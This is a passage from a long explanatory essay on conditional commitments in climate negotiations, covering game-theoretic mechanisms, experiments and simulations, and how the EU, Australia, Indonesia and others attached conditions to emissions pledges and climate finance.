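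Heitzig's main result therefore uses a stricter test, the *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no group of parties can change their choices together in a way that benefits every member. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) points out that ordinary games almost never have such an equilibrium, and gives a three-player game that lacks one even when players can use conditional strategies. Heitzig shows that the outcomes of strong equilibria in his mechanism are exactly those in the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own while everyone else did what they would do without a deal.

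The proof assumes that each party prefers to do less itself and is never harmed when others do more. It also assumes that commitments are binding and that parties may submit only rules that never lower their own commitment as others do more. The result doesn't guarantee that a core outcome exists, though Heitzig proves that one does for a class of cases that includes the ten countries, whose benefits rise in proportion to the number of cuts.

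An agreement can be in the core even if some countries don't contribute. Suppose seven of the ten countries cut. Those seven get 3 each, and the three free-riders get 7 each. The seven could do better only if at least one free-rider started cutting. That country would then get at most 6, so it wouldn't agree, and the outcome is in the core. If only five cut, the free-riders get 5 each, and all ten countries would gain if everyone cut, because each would get 6. The theory rules out the five-country agreement in the table above but still allows three of the ten countries to free-ride.

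The core also does not always contain the outcome with the highest total welfare. In another of Heitzig's examples, with three countries, country 1 is harmed least by climate change and can cut emissions most cheaply. To maximize total welfare, it should make the largest cut, 9 units instead of the 2 it would choose alone. Applying his formula shows that this would lower country 1's welfare from 5.5 to 0, while the other two would gain about 27 between them. Country 1 would refuse, although the others would gain more than enough to compensate it. (Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still sustain this outcome, but this claim conflicts with his own theorem, because country 1 does better with no deal.) A promise to act if others act is not enough here, and the countries would have to add a support condition.

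### Simulated players

Proving that a good equilibrium exists doesn't show that anyone will find it. Heitzig and colleagues tested this by simulating two identical countries. Each chooses what share of its emissions to cut, and the cost rises with the square of that share. Acting alone, each country does best by cutting 0.3, for a combined payoff of 1.442. If both cut 0.6, the combined payoff is 1.496, the highest possible. But each is tempted to cheat, because a country that cuts only 0.3 while its partner stays at 0.6 gets about 0.775 instead of 0.748.

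With conditional commitments, both countries can offer to cut 0.6 if the average cut is at least 0.6. Neither can then gain by returning to 0.3, because the other would be free to do the same.

The researchers tested whether simulated countries would discover this by trial and error, using a standard machine-learning method supplied by the organisers of a climate negotiation competition. The countries did not discover it, and their combined payoff was about 1.47, roughly halfway between the payoffs from no agreement and from the best one. Results from a more realistic model of the world economy were too inconclusive for the researchers to use as evidence. They blame the learning method, which treated the other country as a fixed part of the environment even though it was learning too.

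Heitzig's own simulations went better. His three countries took turns revising their rules, each starting from its favourite outcome among those the others' rules allowed. Nearly all of the 100 runs came close to the core within 30 simulated years. But these countries used a learning rule he had designed specially, while the competition used a general method. The mechanism seems to work well when the parties already understand it, but less reliably when they have to discover it by chance.

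### Experiments with people

People have found good agreements more readily than the simulated countries did. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann 2015) reports the first laboratory test, in which 195 participants at Heidelberg University played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a common project. A contribution gave each of the five players 6 points, so the contributor lost 4 and the group gained 20.

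In some groups, each player simply chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player chose a number from 0 to 5, which meant "I will contribute only if at least this many others do". Since there were only four others, 5 meant never. A computer then picked the largest set of contributors that met everyone's condition. For example, if three players chose 2, one chose 4 and one chose 5, the first three contributed.

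Over the last ten rounds, players who could set conditions contributed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the other groups. Reischmann also ran a harder version, in which each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and didn't know who else was in that position. Among the players who benefited, the rates were 81 and 53 per cent. But in this version, contributions fell sharply at the very end. Some players tried to free-ride, and contributions in their groups collapsed because the others' promises depended on theirs.

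All 14 groups that reached a stable outcome under the conditional mechanism were efficient by Reischmann's definition, though not all of them reached full cooperation. Reischmann counts an outcome as efficient if four or five players contribute, because a lone free-rider gets 34 points and would get only 30 by contributing. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) report the same overall pattern in the journal version, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*.

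Later work weakens the result somewhat. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let players choose how much to contribute. Each player could send two messages of the form "I will contribute x if the total is at least y", using one to secure the current deal and the other to propose a better one. When players knew each other's payoffs, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were clearly higher than in groups that made ordinary voluntary contributions. When players did not know each other's payoffs, the voluntary groups did just as well. This exception is worrying for climate policy because governments rarely know what an emissions cut is worth to another country.

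The preliminary paper *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) cites a newer experiment in which the mechanism worked in groups of 15. It also describes a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000, in which people promised to give x euros if at least x others each promised at least x euros. The fundraiser shows that strangers can understand such an offer and act on it, but nobody ran an ordinary appeal alongside it for comparison.

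### A common carbon price

*How to design climate negotiations* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) proposes replacing all these separate conditions with a single common carbon price, which countries would commit to on the terms "I will if you will".

Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, use a game to show how linking pledges can support cooperation. Ten players have $10 each, and a referee doubles whatever they put into a pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it. If the referee collects exactly what each player pledged, selfish players pledge nothing, and everyone ends with $10. Suppose instead that each player pays only as much as the lowest pledge. A player can then pledge $10 without risking a loss, because if anyone pledges less, everyone pays that lower amount. If they all pledge $10,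 everyone ends with $20.

In the climate version, each country would pledge the carbon price it was willing to charge if the others charged the same. Under the proposal, as summarized in *The Fix*, countries would keep pledge-and-review but raise the common price every five years as far as they could agree. One argument for using a price is that it's a single number, whereas countries at different stages of development would want different emissions targets. According to *The Fix*, the Kyoto negotiators tried ten formulas for setting targets without finding one that everyone accepted. Governments would also keep the revenue from a carbon price, which makes a high one easier to bear.

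The game is persuasive partly because all ten players want the same thing. If one player got nothing back from the pot, that player would pledge $0, and the lowest-pledge rule would hold everyone else to $0 too. Reischmann's groups still cooperated despite such players, because the others could agree to contribute without them. Countries could likewise leave a reluctant government out of the common price, but that government would then free-ride on their efforts.

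A carbon price may also be hard to check, because a government could introduce one and quietly cut its existing fuel taxes by the same amount. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, two contributors to *Global Carbon Pricing*, prefer an international system of tradable emission permits because they think it would be easier to monitor.

### Binding promises

In both the laboratory and the $10 game, a computer or a referee collects the contributions, so nobody can promise to pay and then keep the money. Governments have no such referee. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) notes that a non-binding promise leaves the incentive to defect unchanged unless there is a reward for keeping it or a punishment for breaking it.

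Oechssler and Heitzig both rely on national law to make the commitments binding. In many countries, citizens could sue a government that ignored its own climate law. But a parliament can usually repeal such a law, and courts differ widely in how far they will go against a government. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations but accept that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions, like any treaty.

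Linked promises still have one advantage over unlinked ones. In the ten-country case, a government that wanted to punish a cheat had to decide afresh to hurt itself and eight loyal partners. A conditional law already requires the response, so a government would need new legislation to avoid it. Cheats should therefore take the threat more seriously, provided the other countries notice the cheating.

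### Delay

A country may gain by cheating if the others take years to notice, even if they are sure to respond. Suppose two countries interact repeatedly. In each period, each gets a payoff of 4 if both show restraint and 1 if neither does. A country that cheats while its partner still shows restraint gets 5. The partner takes L periods to discover the cheating and respond, and then never cooperates again.

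The cheat gains 1 in each of the first L periods and loses 3 in every period after that. Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the weight that the country puts on the next period compared with the present one. A δ of 0.9 means that a gain next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. The first L periods then carry a share of 1 − δᴸ of the total weight, and all later periods carry δᴸ. On average, cheating yields 5(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ, or 5 − 4δᴸ, while restraint yields 4. Restraint is at least as good when

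δᴸ ≥ 1/4.

| Periods before cheating is answered (L) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

If each period is a year, a country that discounts the future at 5 per cent could tolerate a delay of 28 years. But a government also has to allow for losing office or for the agreement collapsing. If these risks lower δ to 0.75, restraint survives a delay of four years but not five. Official climate data arrive about that late, and governments would then need more time to respond.

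The threshold of 1/4 depends on the payoffs and rises with the reward for cheating. If a cheat got 10 per period instead of 5, the condition would be δᴸ ≥ 2/3. With δ at 0.75, the partner would then have to respond after a single period. Linked pledges therefore work worst where cheating brings a large, quick gain and is hard to detect.

### Assurance games

All of this assumes that cheating on a restrained partner pays, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it yields 3 rather than 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Now a country does best by showing restraint if its partner does, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. There is no gain from cheating for a slow response to protect, so the delay formula no longer applies. (Which of the two games AI developers are playing is a matter of dispute.)

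Cooperation can still fail, because neither country wants to be restrained alone. Suppose a country gets 0 if it shows restraint and its partner does not. It should then show restraint only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint may therefore give it up out of mistrust. Inspections help here too, but by reassuring a willing partner rather than by catching a cheat.

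Talking is of limited help in this version of the game because a country benefits from its partner's restraint even if it plans none of its own (it gets 3 rather than 1), so it has a reason to promise restraint either way. Oechssler cites an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that such promises should have no effect in theory, though they do help in experiments with evenly matched players. A binding conditional pledge avoids this problem because a country that commits to restraint if its partner does the same is never left to act alone. Once both have made the commitment, neither has any reason to break it.

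## Climate pledges conditional on other countries' action

Under the Copenhagen Accord, governments sent the UNFCCC secretariat their emission targets for 2020, and several rich countries attached conditions about what other countries did. Each government wrote its condition separately and in its own words, and nobody was responsible for working out which offers could take effect together.

### The EU's offer to go to 30 per cent

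In 2007, EU leaders promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if others joined in. The 20 per cent target became EU law at the end of 2008, as EUbusiness recounts, and the EU submitted both targets after Copenhagen. UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014) states that the EU would move to 30 per cent as part of a global and comprehensive agreement for the years after 2012, "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contribute "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities".

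The EU put no number on "comparable", and whether another country's pledge qualified depended heavily on how it was measured. The United States had offered to cut emissions by 17 per cent from 2005 levels, against the EU's 20 per cent from 1990 levels. Measured from 1990, the American cut was only about 4 per cent, because US emissions were much higher in 2005 than in 1990. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, observe that governments tend to invoke whichever principle of fairness favours them.

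Governments asked the secretariat for a paper to help them compare each other's efforts, and UNFCCC documents show that they later set up a work programme to clarify the targets. Neither step gave anyone the power to rule that the EU must raise its target to 30 per cent, so that decision stayed with the EU. Its emissions trading law required the Commission to report within three months of the EU signing a suitable international agreement, after which the member states and the European Parliament would have had to legislate.

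In May 2010, the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, presented the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), the final text of which stated that the conditions were "clearly not met". That sentence was missing from a draft that the news agency AFP had seen a week earlier. Germany, France and other members had opposed a unilateral move to 30 per cent the day before the launch, according to AFP's report, carried in Wild Singapore News' *Climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard claims that economic crisis has made it cheaper* (2010).

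In October, environment ministers agreed to keep examining the question under the "strategic direction" of the European Council, where heads of government sit (Council of the European Union, *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions*, 2010). The leaders who judged whether other countries had done enough would therefore also have to defend the cost at home.

The recession had lowered European emissions so far that a 30 per cent cut now cost less than the EU had expected, which made it easier to go ahead alone. But a cheaper cut was also a smaller concession to offer other countries in exchange for theirs. *CO2 Reduction beyond 20% (Communication)*, from the German think tank cep, called it alarming that the Commission was even keeping open the option of acting alone, arguing that this would cost the EU money and achieve nothing for the climate.

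The 30 per cent target never took effect. Hovi and colleagues report that by May 2013 EU leaders were insisting on "competitive" energy prices. The comprehensive agreement the EU had asked for came only in December 2015, in Paris, and the pledges made there covered the years after 2020. In November 2020, an EU presentation to the UNFCCC (2020) still gave the binding target for 2020 as 20 per cent.

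EU emissions fell by more than either target required. They were 22 per cent below 1990 levels in 2017, according to a European Environment Agency report covered by BSS (2019), and in 2020 the 27 countries left in the EU after Brexit were 31 per cent below. The pandemic accounts for part of the 2020 drop, and a single year at 31 per cent does less for the climate than a decade of rules designed to reach 30 per cent. But the EU had comfortably beaten its unconditional target even before the pandemic. It may have set that target low to keep something to bargain with, though the recession, which nobody could have allowed for in 2007, also reduced emissions.

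### Australia's three levels

Australia filed a more detailed pledge to cut emissions by 5 per cent from 2000 levels by 2020 unconditionally, and by up to 15 per cent or by 25 per cent depending on what other countries did. The government also published a policy that spelled out the conditions for each step.

Australia, unlike the EU, also had an official body outside the government that checked the conditions. This body, the Climate Change Authority, could recommend climate targets but not set them. Its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) went through the conditions clause by clause. In the table, "ppm" means parts per million of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, counted as carbon dioxide.

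| Australian cut | What others had to do | Finding in February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | – |
| More than 5% | Rich countries name targets, and China and India name verifiable actions; major emitters make these credible; rules on accounting and carbon markets are clear | All three conditions met |
| 15% | Global action on track for 510–540 ppm; rich countries together cut 15–25% from 1990 levels; major developing countries make verifiable commitments; forests and carbon markets progress | Two conditions met, two partly met |
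| 25% | Global action on track for 450 ppm or less; rich countries together cut at least 25%; major developing countries go at least 20% below their projected emissions; broad coverage, finance and working carbon markets | One condition partly met, four not met |

Numbers made the conditions easier to check but didn't settle every case. For the 15 per cent level, most studies put the world on course for about 550 ppm, just outside the range, with a wide margin of error. Estimates of the rich countries' combined cut ranged from 12 to 18 per cent, on either side of the lower limit of 15. The Authority called the result unclear and accepted that reasonable readers could disagree.

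Four industry groups argued that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had not been met, because developing countries had not committed to restrain their emissions substantially and other rich countries had not matched Australia. The Authority answered that these requirements applied only to the 15 and 25 per cent levels.

Tony Abbott, whose conservative coalition had taken office in September 2013, had already told reporters that November that the government would meet the 5 per cent target but had "made no commitments to go further than that", SBS reported. Erwin Jackson of the Climate Institute, a campaign group, pointed out that the coalition had supported the full range since 2009. The environment minister, Greg Hunt, said that Australia would review its target in 2015 and would raise it only if others made comparable commitments that were "binding". The Conversation's *Is Australia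 shirking its international climate commitments?* reports that he treated this as the critical test. But the published conditions did not require a binding treaty, and the Authority's report called the belief that they did a common misconception.

The Climate Change Authority recommended a 15 per cent reduction target, plus the allowance left over from Australia's first Kyoto target. This would have limited emissions to 4,193 million tonnes from 2013 to 2020, against 4,619 million under the 5 per cent target, a difference of roughly nine months of Australian emissions. The government kept the 5 per cent target, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. In a later report, the Authority repeated that other countries had done enough for Australia to go some way beyond 5 per cent, but the target again stayed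 the same.

So a met condition did not bind Australia to a larger cut, but the policy's wording had not clearly required one. The policy stated that the government "will not increase Australia's emissions reduction target above 5 per cent until" others had met the first set of conditions. This ruled out an early increase but did not require one once the conditions were met. The 15 per cent offer was for a cut of "up to" that amount, so a government could satisfy it with a cut of 6 per cent. The 25 per cent offer was the only one in which Australia said it would make a definite cut if others acted, and the Authority found that they had not met its conditions. Australia's case is therefore not a fair test of whether a government honours its trigger, which would need a pledge of a definite cut with a condition that others then meet.

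### Norway, Japan and New Zealand

Three other countries made offers of the same kind. The last column gives the position in the UNFCCC's compilation of May 2014.

| Country | Unconditional part | Conditional part | Condition | Result by May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% below 1990 | A global agreement in which major emitters accept cuts in line with a 2°C limit | Still at 30%, with 40% on offer |
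| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | A fair framework that includes all major economies, with ambitious targets from them | Replaced by 3.8% below 2005 |
| New Zealand | None at first, then 5% below 1990 | 10–20% below 1990 | A comprehensive agreement that passes five tests, one of them comparable effort by developed countries | At 5%, with 10–20% on offer |

Japan's case shows the risk of making a whole pledge conditional. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its new target left out nuclear power. That target, a 3.8 per cent cut from 2005 levels, was about 3 per cent above the 1990 level. Japan revised its pledge after its energy supply changed, and other countries' failure to act had little to do with it. But because the original pledge had no unconditional part, Japan had no minimum to fall back on when the 25 per cent cut became too hard.

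New Zealand also began with only a conditional range, but then moved the other way by adding a firm 5 per cent target. If others met all five tests, it remained "ready to consider taking on further targets", but it did not promise to adopt one. Norway's 30 per cent target was also conditional, since Norway assumed that it could keep buying foreign emission credits as it had under Kyoto.

### Conditions that waited for each other

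Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein offered emissions cuts of 30 per cent on nearly the same terms as the EU. Russia offered cuts of 15 to 25 per cent, depending partly on whether all major emitters took on legally binding obligations. Many of these governments were therefore waiting for "comparable" action from countries that were also waiting for it.

Heitzig's mechanism deals with this problem by starting from everyone's highest offer and checking which conditions hold. Governments could not have run that check on the Copenhagen pledges, because nobody can calculate whether a cut is "comparable" or "adequate". Australia's conditions did include the necessary numbers, but the Authority judged that the rich countries' targets were unlikely to add up to 25 per cent even on the most favourable assumptions. Australia's highest offer would therefore probably have been eliminated in the first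 round.

Canada linked its pledge to a single country. It offered to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels, "to be aligned with" whatever target the United States enacted in law. The United States also offered 17 per cent, anticipating a climate bill then before Congress. Canada's target therefore depended on a vote over which even American negotiators had little control. The Senate never passed the bill, though both governments kept the 17 per cent target on paper.

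### Whether a European cut could have moved others

An upward condition can also fail because the offer is too small. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal and colleagues (2012) asked whether a conditional commitment by a major actor such as the EU could induce the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. They first estimated how one actor's emissions cuts would change the cost of the others' cuts, then examined how domestic politics affected the willingness of the EU and the United States to contribute.

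Underdal and colleagues found that an emissions cut by any actor lowers the cost of cutting for all the others. Competition is one likely reason, since a steelmaker that pays for its emissions loses fewer customers if its foreign rivals pay too. The lower costs widen what the researchers call the settlement range, the set of deals that every side would prefer to no deal.

In the ten-country case, four countries that cut together only break even, because each gets 4 in benefits and pays 4. If one country's cut lowered the others' cost to 3.5, each of those others would gain 0.5, making a four-country deal worthwhile for them. Even at that lower cost, a country that cut alone would lose 2.5, so it would not act without the deal. Underdal and colleagues similarly concluded that the savings for the real actors existed but seemed too small to change policy significantly in any country acting alone.

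Emissions trading would cut the total cost further, because countries could pay for reductions wherever that was cheapest. It would also move wealth between countries, which governments find hard to defend at home. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, its environment minister, Peter Kent, complained that staying would have meant sending $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 for every Canadian family.

Underdal and colleagues argue that domestic politics made a deal less likely because it tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policy. According to Hovi and colleagues, this happens because the costs of climate policy come soon and fall on a few industries that notice them, while the benefits come late and are spread thinly over everyone. An offer from the EU might have lowered an American power company's costs slightly, but not enough to end its opposition, and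 the company would still have had allies in the Senate.

### The 2014 announcement by the United States and China

Officials from the two largest emitters, the United States and China, instead worked on their countries' next climate targets in confidential talks for months, so each government knew what the other would pledge before it committed itself in public. Presidents Obama and Xi presented the targets side by side in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

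Neither country made its target conditional on the other's action. Any bargaining was over by the time the presidents spoke, and nobody had to decide later whether China's effort was "comparable" to America's. The EU, by contrast, had published its offer and then waited for other countries to respond.

The arrangement suited two countries that together produced over 37 per cent of the world's emissions in 2009, by the Climate Change Authority's figures. They could also build on a smaller deal from June 2013, when Obama and Xi agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. A private exchange among the dozens of countries that the EU's condition covered would have been much harder to arrange.

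It is uncertain how much each side influenced the other's target. China was considering an absolute cap on its emissions in 2013, a year before the announcement, and Obama had already published a plan to regulate power plants, so both countries might have chosen similar targets without the talks. But the talks clearly let each president show sceptics at home that the other country was acting too.

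Not every country raised its pledge after the announcement, which came days before a G20 summit in Brisbane where Obama pressed rich countries to do more. When a German journalist asked Abbott whether Australia's plans would change, he stood by the 5 per cent target and contrasted Australia with countries that had missed their commitments, according to The New Daily (2014).

The US and Chinese targets were not formally linked, so the deal protected neither country if the other pulled out. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no clause released China from its target, and China kept the target.

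### Conditions in later plans

The EU and Australia dropped this kind of condition from their next targets. The EU's 55 per cent target for 2030 did not depend on other countries' action, and the Council of the European Union records it as binding. Hunt, Abbott and Bishop, in *Joint Media Release with Hon Tony Abbott MP, Prime Minister*, described Australia's 2030 target as "comparable to the targets of other developed countries". Australia had previously made comparable effort a condition for doing more, but now cited it to argue that it was doing enough.

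The Paris Agreement may have made explicit conditions less necessary. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) describes the agreement's cycle of pledges as a form of implicit conditionality, because a government can see what others have promised and done before it raises its own target. A government disappointed by the others can raise its target by less, without having to declare that they did not meet a condition.

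Explicit conditions remain common elsewhere. Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 countries whose NDCs depend on either money or other countries' policies, but they do not give separate totals. More of these NDCs almost certainly depend on money than on other countries' policies, since the UNFCCC's 2023 synthesis did not list comparable cuts by other countries among the conditions it found.

In its 2022 plan, Mexico said it would raise its 2030 target from 35 to 40 per cent below projected emissions if international finance and technology transfer grew, and if other countries, mainly the largest emitters, made efforts in keeping with the most ambitious goals of the Paris Agreement. Mexico did not quantify those efforts or specify who would judge them. In this respect, its condition is closer to the EU's 2007 offer than to Australia's 25 per cent condition, which at least set one percentage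 for rich countries, another for developing countries and a year for both.

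## Climate pledges conditional on finance

The conditions in Mexico's plan include money as well as action by other countries. Money is the more common condition, and it has a stronger legal basis because rich countries have promised since 1992 to help pay for climate policy in poorer ones.

### The treaty basis

Under Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will "depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on money and technology. Taken literally, this is a downward condition on the whole treaty, since poor countries may do less if rich ones don't pay. It had little practical effect at first because the convention set no emission targets for developing countries, so they had few commitments to scale back.

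Under the Paris Agreement every country has a plan, so the link between finance and climate action matters more. Article 4.5 entitles developing countries to support in carrying out their plans and recognises that more support "will allow for higher ambition". This is closer to an upward condition, in which a country does more if others act, except that the others provide money instead of matching emissions cuts. Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide the money but doesn't specify a total or each country's share, so a developing country that receives too little can't show which government failed to meet its obligation.

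Separately, developed countries promised at Copenhagen in 2009 to reach $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they later extended the promise to 2025. They missed the deadline and first reached the sum in 2022, according to *NDCs, NCQG, and Financing the Transition*, a briefing for the Energy Transitions Commission (Lam and Audino, 2024).

### Many conditions, few of them precise

*Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2020) analysed all 168 first-round NDCs. In 136 of them, about four in five, the country made some or all of its contribution conditional on support. This support could be finance for cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, technology transfer, or capacity building (training people and strengthening institutions). Most developing countries also promised some measures unconditionally.

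The conditions were often poorly defined, and meeting them all would have cost far more than the $100 billion a year that donors had promised. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019) estimates that this sum would pay for all the fully conditional plans but only about 23 per cent of the partly conditional ones, which implies that the partly conditional plans would cost more than $400 billion a year. Donors were also never going to spend the whole $100 billion on NDCs.

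Pauw and colleagues also compared the countries that asked for support with those that received climate aid. Poorer countries were more likely to make their plans conditional on support, but donors supported upper-middle-income countries about as widely as poor ones. In almost every income group, more countries had received climate aid than had made their plans conditional on it. But this comparison counts countries rather than dollars, so a country with one small grant counts as a recipient even if it needed far more.

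Governments kept using conditions in the newest round of pledges. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that 154 parties had filed 127 new plans by the end of August 2026 (the EU files one for all its members), and that the UNFCCC still had to publish separate emissions totals with and without the conditional elements. More countries now include cost estimates. TheCable's *UN projects 10% global emissions decline by 2035* (2025) puts the combined cost at nearly $2 trillion for the countries that estimated it, when the UNFCCC's synthesis covered only 64 parties.

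Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger count more than 120 countries with conditional commitments, while Heitzig and colleagues write that very few NDCs use conditionality in a concrete way. These claims can both be right because Aklin and colleagues count any plan that contains a condition, whereas Heitzig and colleagues look for plans from which a reader could work out what a country must do once a given condition holds. Pauw and colleagues' finding of poorly defined conditions suggests that few plans meet this stricter standard.

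A country that wanted to meet the stricter standard might write: "We will cut emissions by 10 per cent without help, by 15 per cent if we receive $2 billion a year, and by 20 per cent if we receive $4 billion." This is a conditional commitment function with money as the input. Many governments instead give two precise emissions targets and make the higher one depend on "international support", without specifying an amount.

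### Indonesia's two targets

In its first NDC, Indonesia promised to bring its 2030 emissions 29 per cent below the level it projected without new policies, or up to 41 per cent below with support. In 2022 it raised the two figures to 31.89 and 43.2 per cent. Its projection was 2,869 million tonnes, so the difference between the two 2022 targets is about 325 million tonnes. Indonesia did not specify how much support it would need for the higher target to apply. Separately, its government estimated that its plans for cutting emissions up to 2030 would cost about $280 billion.

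In November 2022, Indonesia agreed on a Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP), in which a group of rich countries helps finance one country's move away from coal power. South Africa had the first JETP, in 2021, and Vietnam and Senegal later got their own. Indonesia's partners, led by the United States and Japan, promised $20 billion over three to five years, half of it public and half from private banks. In turn, Indonesia aimed to limit its power-sector emissions in 2030 to 290 million tonnes, instead of the 357 million it had expected. This 67-million-tonne cut is about a fifth of the difference between its two national targets.

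Indonesia's 2023 investment plan estimated that its priorities would cost about $97 billion by 2030, excluding the coal plants that nickel smelters and other factories run for their own use. Of roughly $11.5 billion in public money, less than $300 million was grants and technical assistance. Most of the rest was loans and guarantees, which suit a solar farm because it earns money to repay them, but closing a coal plant early earns nothing. Lam and Audino class early closure among the measures unlikely to happen without grants or cheap credit. In late 2025 the government dropped its best-known plan for an early closure, that of the Cirebon-1 plant on Java.

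The United States had left the partnership in March 2025, along with those for South Africa and Vietnam. It withdrew a pledge of about $2 billion to Indonesia, very little of which was grants. Germany replaced it as co-leader, and Indonesian ministers announced that the partnership would continue. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement, the Indonesian president's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, had asked why Indonesia should comply if the United States would not. He was describing enforcement reciprocity, but Indonesia stayed in the Paris Agreement and filed a new plan in October 2025.

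Nobody can tell whether the American exit released Indonesia from its 43.2 per cent target, because the NDC had no clause about the partnership and the partnership had none about the NDC's higher target. Indonesia could honestly claim both that the condition held in part, since it did receive international support, and that the support fell far short of $280 billion.

### What the conditional parts are worth

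The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the Paris temperature goals every year in its Emissions Gap Report. According to the 2026 edition, world emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes (summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). If countries carried out their new plans, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

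The low end of each range appears to exclude the conditional parts of the pledges, and the high end to include them. The UNFCCC measures its cuts of 6 and 9 per cent for 2035 from 2019, when emissions were lower than in UNEP's baseline, which makes them look much smaller than UNEP's 11 and 15 per cent. Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) gives a UNFCCC projection of 48.9 billion tonnes, about 12 per cent below the 2019 level, so the 2019 level was about 55.6 billion tonnes. Measured from that level, UNEP's cuts are about 6 and 11 per cent.

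| Estimate | Without conditional parts | With conditional parts |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP 2026: emissions in 2030, from 2025 | −5% | −8% |
| UNEP 2026: emissions in 2035, from 2025 | −11% | −15% |
| UNFCCC 2026: emissions in 2035, from 2019 | −6% | −9% |
| UNEP 2025: warming this century | up to 2.5°C | up to 2.3°C |

On these figures, the conditional parts would cut emissions by about 2 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Even if donors paid for all of them, the world would still miss its climate goals. UNEP calculates that with every conditional part in place, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes too high to keep warming below 2°C, and 16 billion too high for its best remaining scenario, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

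The warming estimates in the last row come from UNEP (2025). The 2026 edition projects more warming, 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the edition and blames the American withdrawal and upward revisions to past emissions. She does not say how much each contributed. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP no longer counts the American pledge and instead uses a projection of current US policies.

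These totals also assume that meeting a target changes a country's emissions. If emissions were going to fall below the conditional target anyway, money for that target would lower the pledged figure but not actual emissions.

### The 2024 finance goal

At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments replaced the $100 billion promise with the new collective quantified goal. Developed countries are to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, from public and private sources. Governments also called on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion a year by the same date, but no specific actor is responsible for meeting that figure. India's delegate objected to the deal minutes after its adoption.

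The Baku decision itself puts the costs that developing countries have reported in their NDCs at $455 to $584 billion a year up to 2030. The $300 billion a year is not due until 2035, and even if all of it arrived immediately, it would cover only half to two-thirds of those costs. It also has to pay for adaptation, much of which earns no revenue and attracts few private investors.

Worldwide climate finance has grown, but very little of it goes to the poorest countries. The Straits Times reports that it averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, a third more than in the two years before. Most of that was private investment in things like renewable power, heat pumps and electric cars. Lam and Audino estimate that the world needs to invest about $3.5 trillion a year in cutting emissions up to 2050, with most of the money coming from investors who expect a return. They estimate that measures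 such as closing coal plants and stopping deforestation, which need grants or cheap loans, require about $300 billion a year until 2030. A country whose conditional target depends on those measures gains little from growth in private solar investment.

Governments also disagreed about who should pay. Before the Baku summit, the EU, Japan, the United States and Australia wanted to add countries such as China and Saudi Arabia to the 24 that had paid until then. The final decision encourages developing countries to contribute but does not require them to. No donor has a fixed share, so the American exit did not oblige the others to pay more.

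### Waiting for each other

A pledge conditional on support can stall in the same way as a pair of pledges in which each country promises to act if the other does, even when donor and recipient are both sincere. The donor wants to see a detailed plan before it commits money, because it is hard to tell from a vague plan what the money will buy. The recipient needs money and staff to write a detailed plan, and its ministers take a political risk if they announce coal plant closures that nobody has yet agreed to fund.

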